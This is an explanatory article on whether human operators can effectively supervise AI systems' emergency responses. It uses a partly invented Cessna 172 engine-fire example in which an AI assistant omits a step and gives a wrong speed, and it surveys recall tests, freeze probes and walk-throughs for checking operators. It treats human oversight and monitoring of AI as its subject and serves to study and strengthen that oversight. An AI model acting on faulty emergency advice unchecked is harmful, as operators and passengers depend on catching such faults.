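# How well humans can supervise AI systems' emergency responses in high-stakes procedures

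## What supervising an emergency response involves

AI systems increasingly propose what to do when something goes wrong in a flight, a surgical operation or an industrial process, and some designs would let them act on their own. The operator is the person who stays in charge of the system while the procedure runs, such as a pilot, surgeon or control-room worker. An emergency response is the set of actions that people or machines take once a procedure has gone dangerously wrong and time is short. Judging whether an operator can supervise a machine's emergency response takes more than checking whether they know the procedure.

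Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence the system's actions or their effects. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop of monitoring and intervention, in which the overseer watches, assesses the risk, decides, acts, and watches again.

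Supervising an emergency response can be divided into three tasks. Before anything goes wrong, the operator can find out how the system would respond and approve, correct or reject that response. While the response runs, the operator monitors it. If it is wrong, the operator intervenes by ignoring a prompt, overriding a command or taking back control altogether (a takeover). Usually, the operator can do only the first task without hurrying.

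Approval is also limited because it covers only the system's stated behaviour, meaning the response that its output, display or documentation describes for a given emergency. Its actual behaviour in the emergency can differ, for example because the software has been updated since the approval or a sensor sends a false reading. Gaube and colleagues point to further reasons specific to AI systems, which are probabilistic and opaque and whose performance changes over time. An operator can therefore approve a response carefully and correctly and still have a bad response to catch later.

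### An engine fire in a light aeroplane

One case, partly invented, will serve throughout. A pilot is flying a Cessna 172, a four-seat aeroplane with a single piston engine, when the engine catches fire. The published response stands in Cessna's *172N POH 1978* (1978), the pilot's operating handbook for one version of the aircraft, and has six steps:

1. Set the mixture control to idle cut-off, which stops fuel from reaching the engine's cylinders.
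2. Turn the fuel selector valve off.
3. Turn the master switch off, which cuts the electrical supply.
4. Shut off cabin heat and cabin air, except for the overhead vents.
5. Glide at 100 knots indicated airspeed. If the fire keeps burning, go faster, in search of a speed at which the fuel and air will no longer burn.
6. Make a forced landing without engine power.

The pilot should not try to restart the engine afterwards.

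The pilot now has a hypothetical AI assistant that runs on a tablet with its own battery, since step three would switch off anything on the aircraft's supply. On the ground, the pilot asks how it would handle an engine fire in flight, and it displays five steps. Everything is right except that the cabin-heat step is missing and the airspeed is given as 85 knots, which in this example is the figure for another type of aircraft.

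Neither fault looks absurd. A Cessna 172 pilot remembers several speeds, and 85 knots fits among them. The same handbook gives 65 knots for the longest glide and 80 to 97 knots for manoeuvring, depending on weight. A list of five steps also looks complete to anyone who doesn't already know that there should be six.

Cessna doesn't give a reason for the cabin-heat step, but it is probably that the heater in an aeroplane like this warms air around the exhaust, so an open heater can carry smoke and fumes from the engine compartment into the cabin. Cessna's handbook for a later version, the 172S, lists closing the cabin heat as the first action when the carbon monoxide warning comes on. The next action is to open the cabin air, which the 172N pilot has to shut in an engine fire. In icing, the 172N pilot has to pull the cabin heat fully on. Procedural knowledge is knowing which steps an emergency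 calls for, in what order and under what conditions. The conditions matter here as much as the steps, because a pilot who remembers only that the cabin heat is involved won't know whether to turn it on or off.

Even the number of steps depends on the model. Cessna (1980) kept all six steps and the 100-knot speed for the 172P, and the Civil Air Patrol, the volunteer auxiliary of the US Air Force, lists the same speed on its own checklist for that aircraft. Cessna lists seven steps for the 172R, which has an auxiliary fuel pump to switch off. Where general advice and a particular handbook disagree, the FAA, the American aviation regulator, gives precedence to the manufacturer's procedure for that make and model. The example is easier than many real cases because there is a written answer to check against.

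A pilot on the ground can compare the assistant's five steps with the handbook line by line. Checking ability here means being able to tell that the steps are faulty, and with the handbook open this takes little more than patience. Without it, the pilot has to notice that a line is missing and doubt a number that looks reasonable.

Suppose the pilot catches and corrects both faults, and the assistant now lists all six steps correctly. The pilot has still checked only its stated behaviour. In an actual fire, it might prompt the pilot through the steps one at a time and leave out the heater again. The pilot would then have to notice the omission and shut off the heater while flying the glide and looking for a field. If the assistant could work the controls itself, the pilot might first have to take back control of the aeroplane.

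### What sets emergencies apart

Engine fires are "extremely rare in flight", according to Cessna, so few pilots will ever have checked an assistant's advice against a real one. Pilots can infer little about how the assistant would handle a fire from its record on ordinary questions, and a good record can even do harm. Sterz and colleagues note that when a system works reliably for a long time, it becomes rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere, and that this encourages automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself.

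Supervisors have little time in an emergency, though how little varies a great deal. After an engine failure just after take-off, a Cessna 172 seldom has the height and speed to turn back to the runway, so the pilot has to lower the nose at once and land more or less straight ahead. Medical emergencies can allow more time. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* (Sriram, Abar and colleagues, 2026) collects targets from clinical guidelines, which call for clinicians to bring systolic pressure below 120 mmHg within 20 minutes for a tear in the wall of the aorta, and to 140–150 mmHg within an hour for bleeding in the brain. Twenty minutes is long enough to get a second opinion, but a pilot with a fire under the engine cowling may not have time to open a book. Cessna's 172S handbook therefore separates the checklists from fuller explanations that pilots can't be expected to consult during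 an emergency, and Cessna asks pilots to study those explanations before flying and review them regularly. To check an AI assistant's response in such an emergency, a pilot has to know already what to check it against.

The information is also incomplete. Low oil pressure with a normal oil temperature may only mean a faulty gauge, but if the pressure is gone and the temperature is rising, the engine is probably about to fail. An operator often has to judge the system's response before knowing which of two such problems is occurring, and the system's diagnosis may be uncertain too. Gaube and colleagues observe that monitoring suffers when the relevant cues are hidden, late or scattered across several systems. In the burning 172, the pilot deliberately gives up some of the cues at step three.

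A supervisor also has to consider the harm of doing nothing, because an emergency continues during a disagreement. An engine fire keeps burning while the pilot and the assistant disagree. The stop button that much thinking about oversight assumes is better suited to a factory robot, since stopping the robot usually ends the danger. Gaube and colleagues count the potential harm of inaction alongside the harm of a wrong intervention. Both kinds of harm can arise in blood pressure treatment. In a trial of treatment for bleeding in the brain that Sriram and colleagues cite, only 33.4% of the intensively treated patients reached the target within an hour. In an American registry of severe hypertension, 6% of patients with neurological emergencies had their pressure fall so far that clinicians had to stop the intravenous drug. Mortality among them was about 3.5 times as high, though this is an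 association, and sicker patients may also be the ones whose pressure collapses. An operator who overrides every response of the system would supervise it poorly, because that would block its correct responses along with its wrong ones.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly to reduce risk, and argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold. These conditions describe what an operator needs in order to do the three tasks.

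The first is causal power, which means that the person can do something that makes a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The second is epistemic access, defined as "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation", which includes what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would bring about. The third is self-control, which means that the person can decide on any of the available actions and carry it out. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means that the person's intentions suit the role. The person wants to reduce the risk and gives other people's interests their due weight.

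The definitions of knowledge and self-control are less demanding than they sound. The pilot needs to know enough to keep the aeroplane safe, but not how the assistant works inside. A reflex can count as self-control, as when someone slams a stop button milliseconds before a robot injures a worker. The definition of power is more demanding than it sounds, because it excludes what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options". These only seem to give the overseer influence, such as a stop button that doesn't work or the right to make decisions that the workplace ignores by default.

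They argue for these conditions from philosophy, law and psychology, and do not measure them. They deliberately leave open how much knowledge and power is "sufficient", because a university's admissions software and a factory robot call for different amounts, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. Gaube and colleagues instead judge oversight by its results, namely whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. Because the result is what counts in an emergency, effective oversight here means that the operator finds a fault and corrects it before it does harm. The four conditions are then most useful as a list of what may have been missing when the operator fails to do so.

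The three tasks lean on the conditions unequally. In the engine-fire example it looks roughly like this:

| Task | Knowledge | Power | Self-control | Intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the stated behaviour | The six steps and the 100 knots, for this model | A way to correct or reject the assistant's list | Little, as long as nothing is on fire | Willingness to hold up a flight over one missing line |
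| Monitoring the response | What the assistant is prompting now, and what the fire is doing | None for the watching itself | Attention, perhaps after hours in which nothing happened | Wanting to find a fault if there is one |
| Intervening | Which action would put things right, and what else it would do | Controls that respond, and enough height left | Deciding under stress and carrying it through | Readiness to overrule the assistant and answer for it |

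Gaube and colleagues connect monitoring mainly with the knowledge condition and intervention mainly with power. Monitoring requires that the information is available and that the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. It could fail at any of these points. The tablet might show only the current step, or the pilot might not glance at it, or might see "85 knots" and take it for a sensible adjustment. Intervention also requires knowledge, because Gaube and colleagues include a correct understanding of the situation in the capacity to intervene. A pilot who is sure that 85 is wrong but can't remember that the correct figure is 100 cannot correct the fault.

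Time pressure can stop an operator from meeting conditions they met a moment earlier. Sterz and colleagues point out that a person with only a few seconds to react to a warning may not learn enough about the situation, and that a person with only a split second to override the system may not manage to press the button. A pilot could therefore meet all four conditions in the briefing room and lack two of them in the air, so a test on the ground, however good, can check only some of what the pilot will need.

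The intentions column matters even when supervisors want to save the aeroplane, because ordinary pressures can also weaken oversight. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report every time they override a system may let a doubtful output stand because they fear they couldn't justify the override. They also worry about conflicts between roles, and a pilot who both uses the assistant and supervises it has two jobs to do during the emergency. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which drew on workshops with participants and research into job design, discusses the four conditions and adds that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, though more motivating and satisfying work could make suitable intentions more likely. That is plausible for long shifts of watching a screen, but it probably matters less in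 the two minutes after the fire starts.

Under the definition that Sterz and colleagues use, a person with power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk, so effectiveness amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A person who lacks the knowledge or the power is therefore not morally responsible. They may still be legally responsible, and Sterz and colleagues warn against reading their definition as a legal one. Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, write that humans remain legally and ethically responsible for a surgical outcome however much technological assistance they use. A surgeon could thus be answerable for a machine's response that the surgeon had no real means of checking or stopping.

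### Where AI takes part in medical emergencies now

*Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), a review by clinicians and engineers, reports that surgical robots remain under direct human control, with limited autonomy on single tasks. Typically, the surgeon sits at a console and the robot's arms follow the surgeon's hands. Autonomous surgery is still at the research stage. In experiments that were not about emergencies, one robot joined sections of intestine in pig models, and another removed gallbladders from pig tissue outside the body.

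Cho and colleagues report that current systems for bone, spine and brain surgery that contain AI largely keep its recommendations separate from the robot's movements, so the surgeon has to turn a suggestion into a command. This is the approval task moved to the moment before the action, so in an emergency it would lose the advantage of being unhurried. Approval can also fail in calmer conditions. In an earlier study by Cho's group, people judged whether a spine-surgery robot's map of the patient lined up with the actual anatomy. They could tell larger errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not well enough for their judgment to be relied on. Cho and colleagues expect that as autonomy grows, robots will carry out parts of operations independently while the surgeon supervises and steps in when needed. Supervision would then depend more on monitoring and intervention.

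The LUCAS device, already in clinical use, carries out an emergency response by compressing the chest of a patient whose heart has stopped. It automates a known, repetitive action, and the surgical-teams review describes it as automation and does not say that it uses AI. The review predicts later closed-loop versions that would monitor the heart and deliver shocks on their own.

Automated blood-pressure control is at an earlier stage. Sriram and colleagues describe the clinical standard as a person reading the monitor and adjusting the infusion pump. Intensive-care nurses who followed detailed instructions for norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, took a median of 32 minutes to reach the goal. Sriram and colleagues automated the adjustments with a conventional control algorithm, not learned AI, which sets the dose from the current error, the accumulated error and the speed of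 change. They tested it in simulation, on a laboratory bench and in anaesthetised pigs. With a drug that lowers pressure, the controller kept the pigs within 5 mmHg of the target 93.8% of the time on average. With norepinephrine the figure was 56.9%, and the pressure did not settle at the target in any trial. The pigs were undergoing other surgery at the time, which makes both results harder to interpret, and human trials have yet to be done. If such a controller reached patients, the nurse would watch for bad adjustments instead of making each one, with perhaps a minute or two to notice them, since the pressure-lowering drug took about one minute to work in the pigs.

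*AnesTRACE* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) evaluated more than 30 AI models on anaesthesia, using material from recorded operations. In the hardest part, a language model worked through 167 episodes with 517 decision points in total. At each point it could request information about the patient and recommend treatment. It then received the next recorded state, which its advice could not affect. The decision points mark changes in the patient that may call for a reassessment, so not all of them are emergencies.

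The leading model made a major or critical safety error in 17.5% of the scored intervention decisions. These errors include consequential omissions and inappropriate delays as well as unsafe actions. A second AI model scored the decisions. Huang and colleagues had trained it on judgments reviewed by anaesthetists, but its training cases overlapped with the test cases, so the exact percentage is somewhat uncertain. No handbook page can settle a dispute, as one can for the Cessna, because several treatment plans may be acceptable for the same patient. The slowest 5% of the leading model's responses took at least 74.3 seconds, while Huang and colleagues set a 30-second requirement for the operating theatre. The anaesthetist could begin to check the full recommendation only after it arrived.

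## Recall tests and what they show about an operator's knowledge

In a recall test, people reproduce a procedure or a situation from memory. Airlines and hospitals already use these tests, which vary in how much help the person gets. In free recall, the examiner names the emergency and the pilot lists everything that should be done. In cued recall, the pilot also gets prompts, such as a picture of the instrument panel or a description of smoke coming from the engine. In a recognition test, the pilot picks the right answer from several, such as a glide speed of 65, 85 or 100 knots for an engine fire.

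Recognising an answer is usually easier than recalling it, since a pilot who couldn't produce the number 100 may still pick it out of three options. Supervising an AI assistant requires both abilities. A pilot can catch a wrong airspeed on the tablet by recognising that it's wrong, but to notice a missing step without the handbook open, they have to recall the step. A multiple-choice test can therefore make a pilot look better at catching omissions than they are.

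### Scoring an answer

An examiner scores a recalled procedure by comparing it with a reference, here the handbook's six steps for an engine fire. The examiner counts omissions, additions, steps in the wrong order and wrong values as errors.

Suppose the Cessna 172N pilot writes these steps from memory: set the mixture to idle cut-off, turn off the master switch, turn off the fuel selector, glide at 100 knots, or faster if the fire keeps burning, and make a forced landing. The pilot also adds a note to try one restart if the flames go out. The answer includes five of the six steps, so it scores 83%.

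A fuller marking would list one omission (the cabin heat), two steps in reverse order, one addition (the restart) and no wrong values. The reversed steps probably matter little, because the pilot can do both within seconds. The restart matters a great deal, because it would send fuel back towards a fire that has only just gone out, and Cessna forbids it. Including it would not change the pilot's score of 83%.

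Someone who sees only the percentage also can't tell which step is missing, and for supervision that may be the most important thing to know. The assistant's first list left out the cabin heat and gave 85 knots. Here is how three pilots with much the same score would fare against it from memory:

| Error in the pilot's own answer | Score | Faults the pilot is equipped to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the cabin heat | 83% | The airspeed only |
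| Leaves out the fuel selector | 83% | Both |
| Lists all six steps but gives 85 knots | 83%, or 100% if the examiner ignores values | The missing cabin-heat step only |

The pilot who forgot the fuel selector arguably made the worst mistake of the three, but would still be the best check on this particular assistant, because the assistant's list includes the fuel selector and the pilot remembers the rest.

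Average scores can be misleading in the same way when people perform the steps instead of reciting them. In *Three-Month Retention of Basic Life Support with an Automated External Defibrillator*, laypeople tested three months after a resuscitation course performed an average of 13 to 14 of 17 skills adequately (about 80%), but only about 11% of them passed. An examiner can guard against this by giving critical steps more weight, or by failing anyone who misses one, but has to decide beforehand which steps are critical.

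### Why some steps have to be in memory

In aviation, the steps that a crew must know by heart are called memory items. The FAA, as quoted in *Checklist Memory Items* (Maltby, 2013), defines them as actions that the crew must take so quickly that consulting a checklist isn't practical, because the delay could cost them control of the aircraft, incapacitate one of them or cause damage that makes continued safe flight improbable. Maltby wrote the review as a graduate trainee at the European aviation regulator, which did not endorse it. *Training Tip*, published by AOPA, an American pilots' association, gives student pilots the same reason for memorising emergency procedures.

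The crew carries out the memory items and then reads the checklist to verify them. British guidance that Maltby cites recommends preferably fewer than four memory items in a drill, and no more than six for a crew of two or more, though it accepts that a pilot flying alone may need more.

These limits exist because memory is unreliable under stress. In one experiment that Maltby describes, healthy adults given the stress hormone cortisone became worse at recalling a list of words they had learned. Recalling a word list is very different from carrying out a well-practised drill, so the size of the effect in a cockpit is unknown.

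There is also some evidence that reading a checklist can work better than relying on memory, even when speed matters. In a United Airlines study of emergency descents, crews working from memory sometimes forgot the speedbrake, a set of panels that help the aircraft descend faster. Crews who read the checklist took longer to complete it but reached a safe altitude sooner. Operators memorise steps because they may not have time to read them, so when they do have time to consult a reference, a test of unaided memory may measure the wrong thing.

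### What airline pilots recalled without warning

*Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items* (Au, 2005), the source for the United study, also reports Au's own experiment, which tested pilots without warning. Airline pilots typically revise their memory items for a proficiency check every 6 or 12 months, so a good result on the check may reflect recent revision. Au recruited 16 Boeing 737 pilots at an airline's crew base and told them the research was about the aircraft's alerting system.

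Each pilot sat in front of a poster of the flight deck while Au described a normal flight and then introduced signs of a failure. The pilots talked through what they would do and could choose a checklist from the airline's handbook. This was cued recall, since the poster and the symptoms were both prompts. Au excluded one pilot who guessed the study's purpose. On average, the pilots had about 13,400 flying hours and had taken their last check six months earlier.

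Pilots had much of their trouble identifying the emergency. Over five scenarios, Au counted 23 errors in choosing the checklist and attributed 20 of them to fixation on a single prominent cue. In the hardest scenario, an engine surge or stall, only one of the 15 pilots chose the right checklist unaided. A second found it after Au used the word "surging". Pilots who worried most about the banging noises chose the checklist for fire and severe engine damage, while those who worried about the exhaust temperature chose one for overheating.

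Many of the pilots' errors in the steps themselves were additions. After both engines failed, two pilots waited three seconds before trying to restart them, a habit they traced to their military flying. Some were willing to let the engines overheat, against the checklist, which could damage engines that had only lost power temporarily in heavy rain. Au found that several additions came from a mistaken idea of how the aircraft worked.

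An added step isn't always a mistake, though. In one scenario, runaway stabilizer trim, the surface that trims the aircraft's pitch moves without being commanded, a failure related to the one in the later 737 MAX accidents. Four pilots added a step to the checklist, using the electric trim switches to oppose the movement. One pilot reported that this had stopped a runaway he had experienced in flight. An examiner who marks strictly against the checklist would still count the added step as an error.

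The study is small, and Au reports no overall percentage of steps recalled. The pilots were volunteers who worked alone instead of in a crew of two, and none of the five failures had a distinct warning light, so diagnosis was harder than it often is. But the pilots were not under stress, and Au suspects that errors could be more frequent in a real emergency.

The selection errors are the more worrying result for someone supervising an AI assistant. The assistant might diagnose the surge correctly and spare the pilot the mistake. But it might also misdiagnose the surge because of the same banging noise. The pilot could then check its response against a perfectly remembered procedure for the wrong emergency and find nothing wrong.

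### How emergency knowledge fades

Resuscitation studies have tested larger groups and retested them after set intervals. In *Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation (CPR) Competency Retention Among Registered Nurses*, AL-Helih, Al-Ruzzieh and colleagues (2026) tested 265 nurses at one centre in Jordan straight after a basic life-support course. All passed the practical test on a manikin. Each nurse then came back once, after one, three or six months.

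The written test had 25 multiple-choice questions, so it measured recognition. Group averages were between 92 and 95 out of 100 just after the course, 86 to 88 at one month, and 79 to 83 at three and six months. The pass mark was 84, so by three months the average scores of both intensive care and general care nurses had fallen below it. The practical results look far worse, with 79% of all the nurses needing remediation after one month, 83% after three and 88% after six.

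Differences in marking explain part of the apparent gap between how well the nurses kept their knowledge and how well they kept their skill. A nurse could get four questions wrong and still pass the written test, but would fail the practical test by missing a single required criterion. Different nurses also returned at each interval, so the figures don't measure how much any individual forgot over time.

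Umuhoza, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of structured basic life-support course on nurses' cardiopulmonary resuscitation knowledge*, followed the same 57 nurses from a children's department in Rwanda before and after a four-hour course. Their average knowledge score rose from 58% to 83% after the course, then fell to 76% six months later. The share who could perform high-quality one-person resuscitation on an infant manikin rose from zero to 63% straight after the course, then fell to 16% at six months.

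The results for each step are more useful than either total. The share of nurses who compressed the chest at an adequate rate fell from 86% after the course to 21% at six months, while the share who compressed deeply enough fell only from 96% to 84%. Nurses improved slightly at giving breaths with a bag and mask, from 93% to 96%. Umuhoza and colleagues suggest that practice made the difference, because nurses at that hospital usually gave the breaths and doctors did most of the compressions. That explanation is plausible, but the study had no comparison group and didn't test it.

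The American Heart Association's *Part 12* (2025), its guidelines on resuscitation training, finds that skills often decay within three months of a course and recommends short booster sessions after a one-off course. In one randomised trial of nurses, those who had monthly boosters were the most likely to perform excellently after a year.

Skills don't always fade before knowledge. *The effectiveness of training in emergency obstetric care*, a review of training for childbirth emergencies, includes a study in which skills lasted for six months while knowledge declined slightly, and a British randomised trial in which knowledge lasted for a year. In another review, *Effectiveness and sustainability of neonatal resuscitation training programs*, about 60% of the studies with the longest follow-up found that gains in knowledge had lasted, and 55% found the same for skills. The difference means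 little because only five studies followed people for more than a year.

Which kind of loss matters depends on the operator's task. A nurse whose own compressions have become too slow may still notice that a machine is compressing too slowly, as long as the nurse remembers the correct rate. If the machine then stops and the nurse has to take over, remembering the rate won't be enough. In either case, an organisation that relies on operators' memories should test them shortly before their next refresher, when they have had the most time to forget, rather than right after the course.

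### Recalling what is happening now

A pilot can know all six steps of an emergency procedure and still lose track of which ones the AI assistant has completed. To check a response as it runs, the pilot must compare what should happen with what is happening, and reciting the procedure tests only knowledge of what should happen. Psychologists call awareness of what is happening "situation awareness". The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defines it as perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding them, and projecting what will happen next.

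The best-known test of what an operator knows during a task is the freeze probe. The reference entry *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)* explains that experimenters stop a simulation at random moments and ask the operator about the situation at that instant. If they asked only at the end, the operator might have forgotten details or pieced together a tidier story. The random timing makes it hard to prepare for the questions.

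In a simulated engine fire, the experimenter might freeze the run 40 seconds in, blank the instruments and the tablet, and ask the pilot:

- What is the airspeed?
- Which step did the assistant prompt last?
- Is the cabin heat open or shut?
- Will the aircraft reach the chosen field?

The experimenter then checks the answers against the simulator's record. A pilot who answers "100 knots" when the aircraft was gliding at 85 may have correctly remembered the speed in the handbook without looking at the airspeed indicator.

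Critics object that the freeze interrupts the task it is meant to measure, and that the answers depend on memory. A pilot who checks the airspeed every few seconds doesn't need to remember it, and so may monitor it well but fail to report it a moment after the dial goes blank. The questions can also direct the pilot's attention. A pilot who has just been asked about cabin heat will probably check it when the run resumes.

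Endsley tested the main objections in two studies in 1995 and reported that the freezes did not disturb behaviour during the trial and that the limits of memory did not distort the answers. Salmon and colleagues later compared several measures in *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*. They found support for freeze probes but doubted the validity of ratings and interviews after a trial. These findings are reasonable support for the method, but a recall test could still miss what a pilot was watching if the pilot hadn't memorised it. Ending each run at the freeze would at least stop the questions from affecting what the pilot does next.

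Freeze probes also need an emergency long enough to interrupt. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 people watched simulated autonomous cars and drones. In the drone scenario, other drones closed in from about 50 metres at 15 metres per second, which leaves a little over three seconds. Wang and colleagues judged freezing impractical in such brief trials, so they had participants rate their own awareness afterwards. They acknowledge the drawback by citing a comparison in which freeze probes measured the accuracy of people's knowledge, while self-ratings were more closely associated with their confidence. Self-ratings may therefore fail to identify a supervisor who is confident but has missed something, which a test of awareness ought to do.

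### Testing grasp as well as facts

A pilot can report the procedure and the situation correctly without understanding why either matters. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to directly test the understanding of people who decide whether to deploy an advanced AI system, often based on a long written argument that it is safe. Barrett and colleagues worry that such an argument, especially one that an AI system helped to write, can look coherent even if nobody involved really understands it.

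Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers show they understand a safety argument by reasoning from its evidence to its claims, explaining it in their own words, predicting what would follow if something changed, challenging it, and revising it. In one of their tests, the decision-maker responds to a plausible automated output that contains a logical flaw. In another, the decision-maker defends the safety argument without help from an AI system.

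These abilities translate fairly easily to the engine fire:

| Ability | A question for the pilot |
|---|---|
| Reason | Why does a fire in the engine call for shutting off the cabin heat? |
| Explain | What is each of the six steps meant to achieve? |
| Predict | Which readings will the assistant lose when the master switch goes off? |
| Challenge | What is wrong with this five-step list? |
| Revise | How should the list change for a 172R, which has an auxiliary fuel pump? |

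A pilot could recite the six steps without being able to answer most of these questions. They might also have revealed the mistaken beliefs behind some of the extra steps in Au's experiment, whereas a marking scheme would only have recorded that a step was added.

The proposal includes a register of what the decision-maker does not understand, with a separate judgement of whether the decision depends on it. Such a register would also suit operators. The pilot doesn't need to know how the assistant's software composes a sentence, and can reasonably trust Cessna's figure of 100 knots without being able to derive it. But the pilot's decision to follow the assistant may depend on knowing whether it can tell a real fire from a faulty sensor.

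Other parts carry over less well. Unlike a pilot with a burning engine, someone deciding on a deployment can ask for more evidence, consult a colleague or postpone the decision. There is also no evidence yet that the tests work. Barrett and colleagues devised them for a fictional robotics company and did not check whether they are practical or can distinguish people who understand from people who don't.

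### From reciting a procedure to supervising a machine

Being able to recite a procedure doesn't show that an operator can supervise the response. The operator may misidentify the emergency, as most of Au's pilots did with the engine surge. They may know the procedure but not what the machine is doing, or they may forget to use it at the right moment. Maltby cites an analysis of 75 memory-related reports from an American database of aviation incidents. In 74 of them, people had forgotten to carry out an intention, and in only one had someone failed to retrieve something they knew. A recall test can't detect forgotten intentions because the examiner's question reminds the operator of the procedure.

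Two of Au's pilots show that an operator can also catch a fault without reciting anything. During a failed engine start on the ground, they opened the checklist for low oil pressure, which led them to steps for shutting down an engine in flight. They noticed that preparing for a single-engine landing made no sense for an aircraft that hadn't taken off, and went to the right checklist. A third pilot saw the same irrelevant steps, skipped them, and continued to the one that shut the engine down. All three used the same handbook, but the first two asked whether the steps made sense.

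The case that an operator needs recall is strongest when the system leaves something out, the operator has no independent reference in view, and there is no time to fetch one. A pilot who doesn't remember the cabin-heat step has no way to notice that the assistant's prompts omit it until smoke enters the cabin and the omission is already doing harm.

Recall is less essential where those circumstances don't hold. A clinician with twenty minutes to lower a patient's blood pressure can look up the target, and an operator may recognise an absurd instruction without being able to recite the right one. Recall is therefore necessary for catching only some faults in some emergencies. In those cases, a failed recall test is more informative than a passed one. A pilot who can't produce the cabin-heat step in a quiet room is unlikely to produce it during a fire. Even a pilot who passes must still identify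 the fire, follow what the assistant is doing and notice the gap.

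## Walk-throughs of an emergency, step by step

In a walk-through, the examiner takes the operator through one emergency from beginning to end, stops wherever the operator has to notice, judge or do something, and asks what they would check and do. A recall test can show that a pilot knows the six steps for an engine fire, but a walk-through gives a better indication of what would make the pilot think of each one in the air. Au's experiment with airline pilots was close to a walk-through, which is how Au could tell which cues had misled the pilots.

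### Four kinds of session

People use the word "walk-through" loosely for several kinds of session, and each can miss things that another would catch.

In a talk-through, the operator and the examiner sit at a table with photographs of the controls. The examiner describes the first signs of trouble, asks what the operator would do, says what happens next, and continues until the emergency is over. A talk-through needs no equipment, so it is easy to repeat with many people. But it doesn't test whether a pilot who says "I'd shut off the cabin heat" can find the knob.

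A walk-through in the strict sense takes place at the real controls or a full-size copy of them. The examiner describes the emergency while the operator points to each display they would read and touches each control they would move. In a parked Cessna, the pilot might reach for the wrong knob or discover that a tablet is covering a switch.

In a think-aloud session, the operator says what they are thinking while performing the task, live or in a simulation. The examiner first lets them practise on something easy, then speaks mainly to remind them to keep talking if they fall silent. What the operator mentions without being asked is evidence of what they noticed.

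Interface designers use a cognitive walkthrough to judge whether a newcomer could work out how to use a system. In its original form, which Wharton and colleagues described in a 1994 practitioner's guide, it doesn't involve an operator. The designers write down the user's goal and the correct sequence of actions. For each action, they ask whether the user would be trying to achieve that effect, would notice the right control, would connect the control with the effect, and would see afterwards that it had worked. If nothing changed on the tablet after the pilot turned off the fuel selector, for example, the designers would record a fault, because the pilot couldn't tell whether the assistant had registered the step. This is a way to find bad design with few resources, but it relies on the designers' guesses about what users would think and notice.

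### Preparing the questions and coding the answers

A talk-through and a walk-through need much the same preparation. The examiner chooses a scenario and sets the decision points, which are the moments when the operator has to notice, judge or do something. For each one, the examiner writes down what the operator could see or hear and what a sound answer would include. It is best to do this before the session, because an examiner who decides afterwards may be too generous to an answer that sounded confident.

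At each decision point, the examiner asks the same four questions:

- What do you see?
- What do you expect to happen next?
- What would you check?
- What would you do?

The question about expectations is especially useful for supervision, because an operator who has no idea what the system should do next has nothing to compare its next action with.

Afterwards, two people independently code the recording by labelling each relevant remark as a cue, an expectation, a check, an action or a condition (such as "if the fire keeps burning"). They then settle their disagreements and compare the result with the notes. They should also record whether the operator raised a point before or after the examiner asked about it. They code a think-aloud session the same way, except that the operator's own actions determine when the important moments come.

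### The engine fire as a walk-through

The pilot sits in a parked Cessna 172N with the engine off and the handbook closed. The examiner describes what the aeroplane is doing, and the tablet shows the assistant's prompts one at a time. As in the earlier example, the assistant leaves out the cabin heat. At each point the examiner asks all four questions, but the table gives only the most revealing one.

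| What happens | Question | What the answer can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke streams from the cowling and the tablet displays "engine fire" | What do you see that tells you it's an engine fire? | Whether the pilot has any evidence besides the tablet's diagnosis |
| The tablet prompts the pilot to set the mixture to idle cut-off | What do you expect to happen next? | Whether the pilot would notice if the engine kept running |
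| The fuel is off, and the tablet prompts the pilot to turn off the master switch | What do you expect to lose when you do that? | Whether the pilot knows which instruments will still work |
| The tablet goes straight on to the glide speed | What would you check? | Whether the pilot notices that the cabin-heat step is missing |
| The aeroplane is gliding at 100 knots and the fire is still burning | What would you do? | Whether the pilot knows when to go faster |
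| The flames go out | What would you do? | Whether the pilot would try to restart the engine |

Two pilots could both list all six steps correctly in the recall test and still respond differently when the tablet skips the cabin heat. One might say that a step is missing and reach for the knob. The other might not check anything yet, but say they would close the heater "if I smelled smoke in here". The second pilot knows the step but would wait for a cue that comes too late, when smoke is already in the cabin.

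A walk-through can also uncover a false belief about the fire. Suppose a pilot would take a fading smell of smoke as a sign that the fire is out. If shutting off the heater keeps smoke out of the cabin, the smell could fade while the engine is still burning, and the pilot would see no reason to glide faster. The pilot's list of steps would still be correct, so the pilot would get full marks on a recall test.

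The pilot's answers may also show how much the pilot depends on the assistant. A pilot who keeps answering "I'd wait for the next prompt" may know the procedure well, but is following the assistant instead of supervising it.

### Walk-throughs before the simulator

In nuclear power, walk-throughs test the written procedure as well as the person. *Review Procedures for the Evaluation of Procedures Generation Packages*, from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes guidelines from 1982 that help plants write emergency operating procedures for a broad range of accidents, including those in which several pieces of equipment fail.

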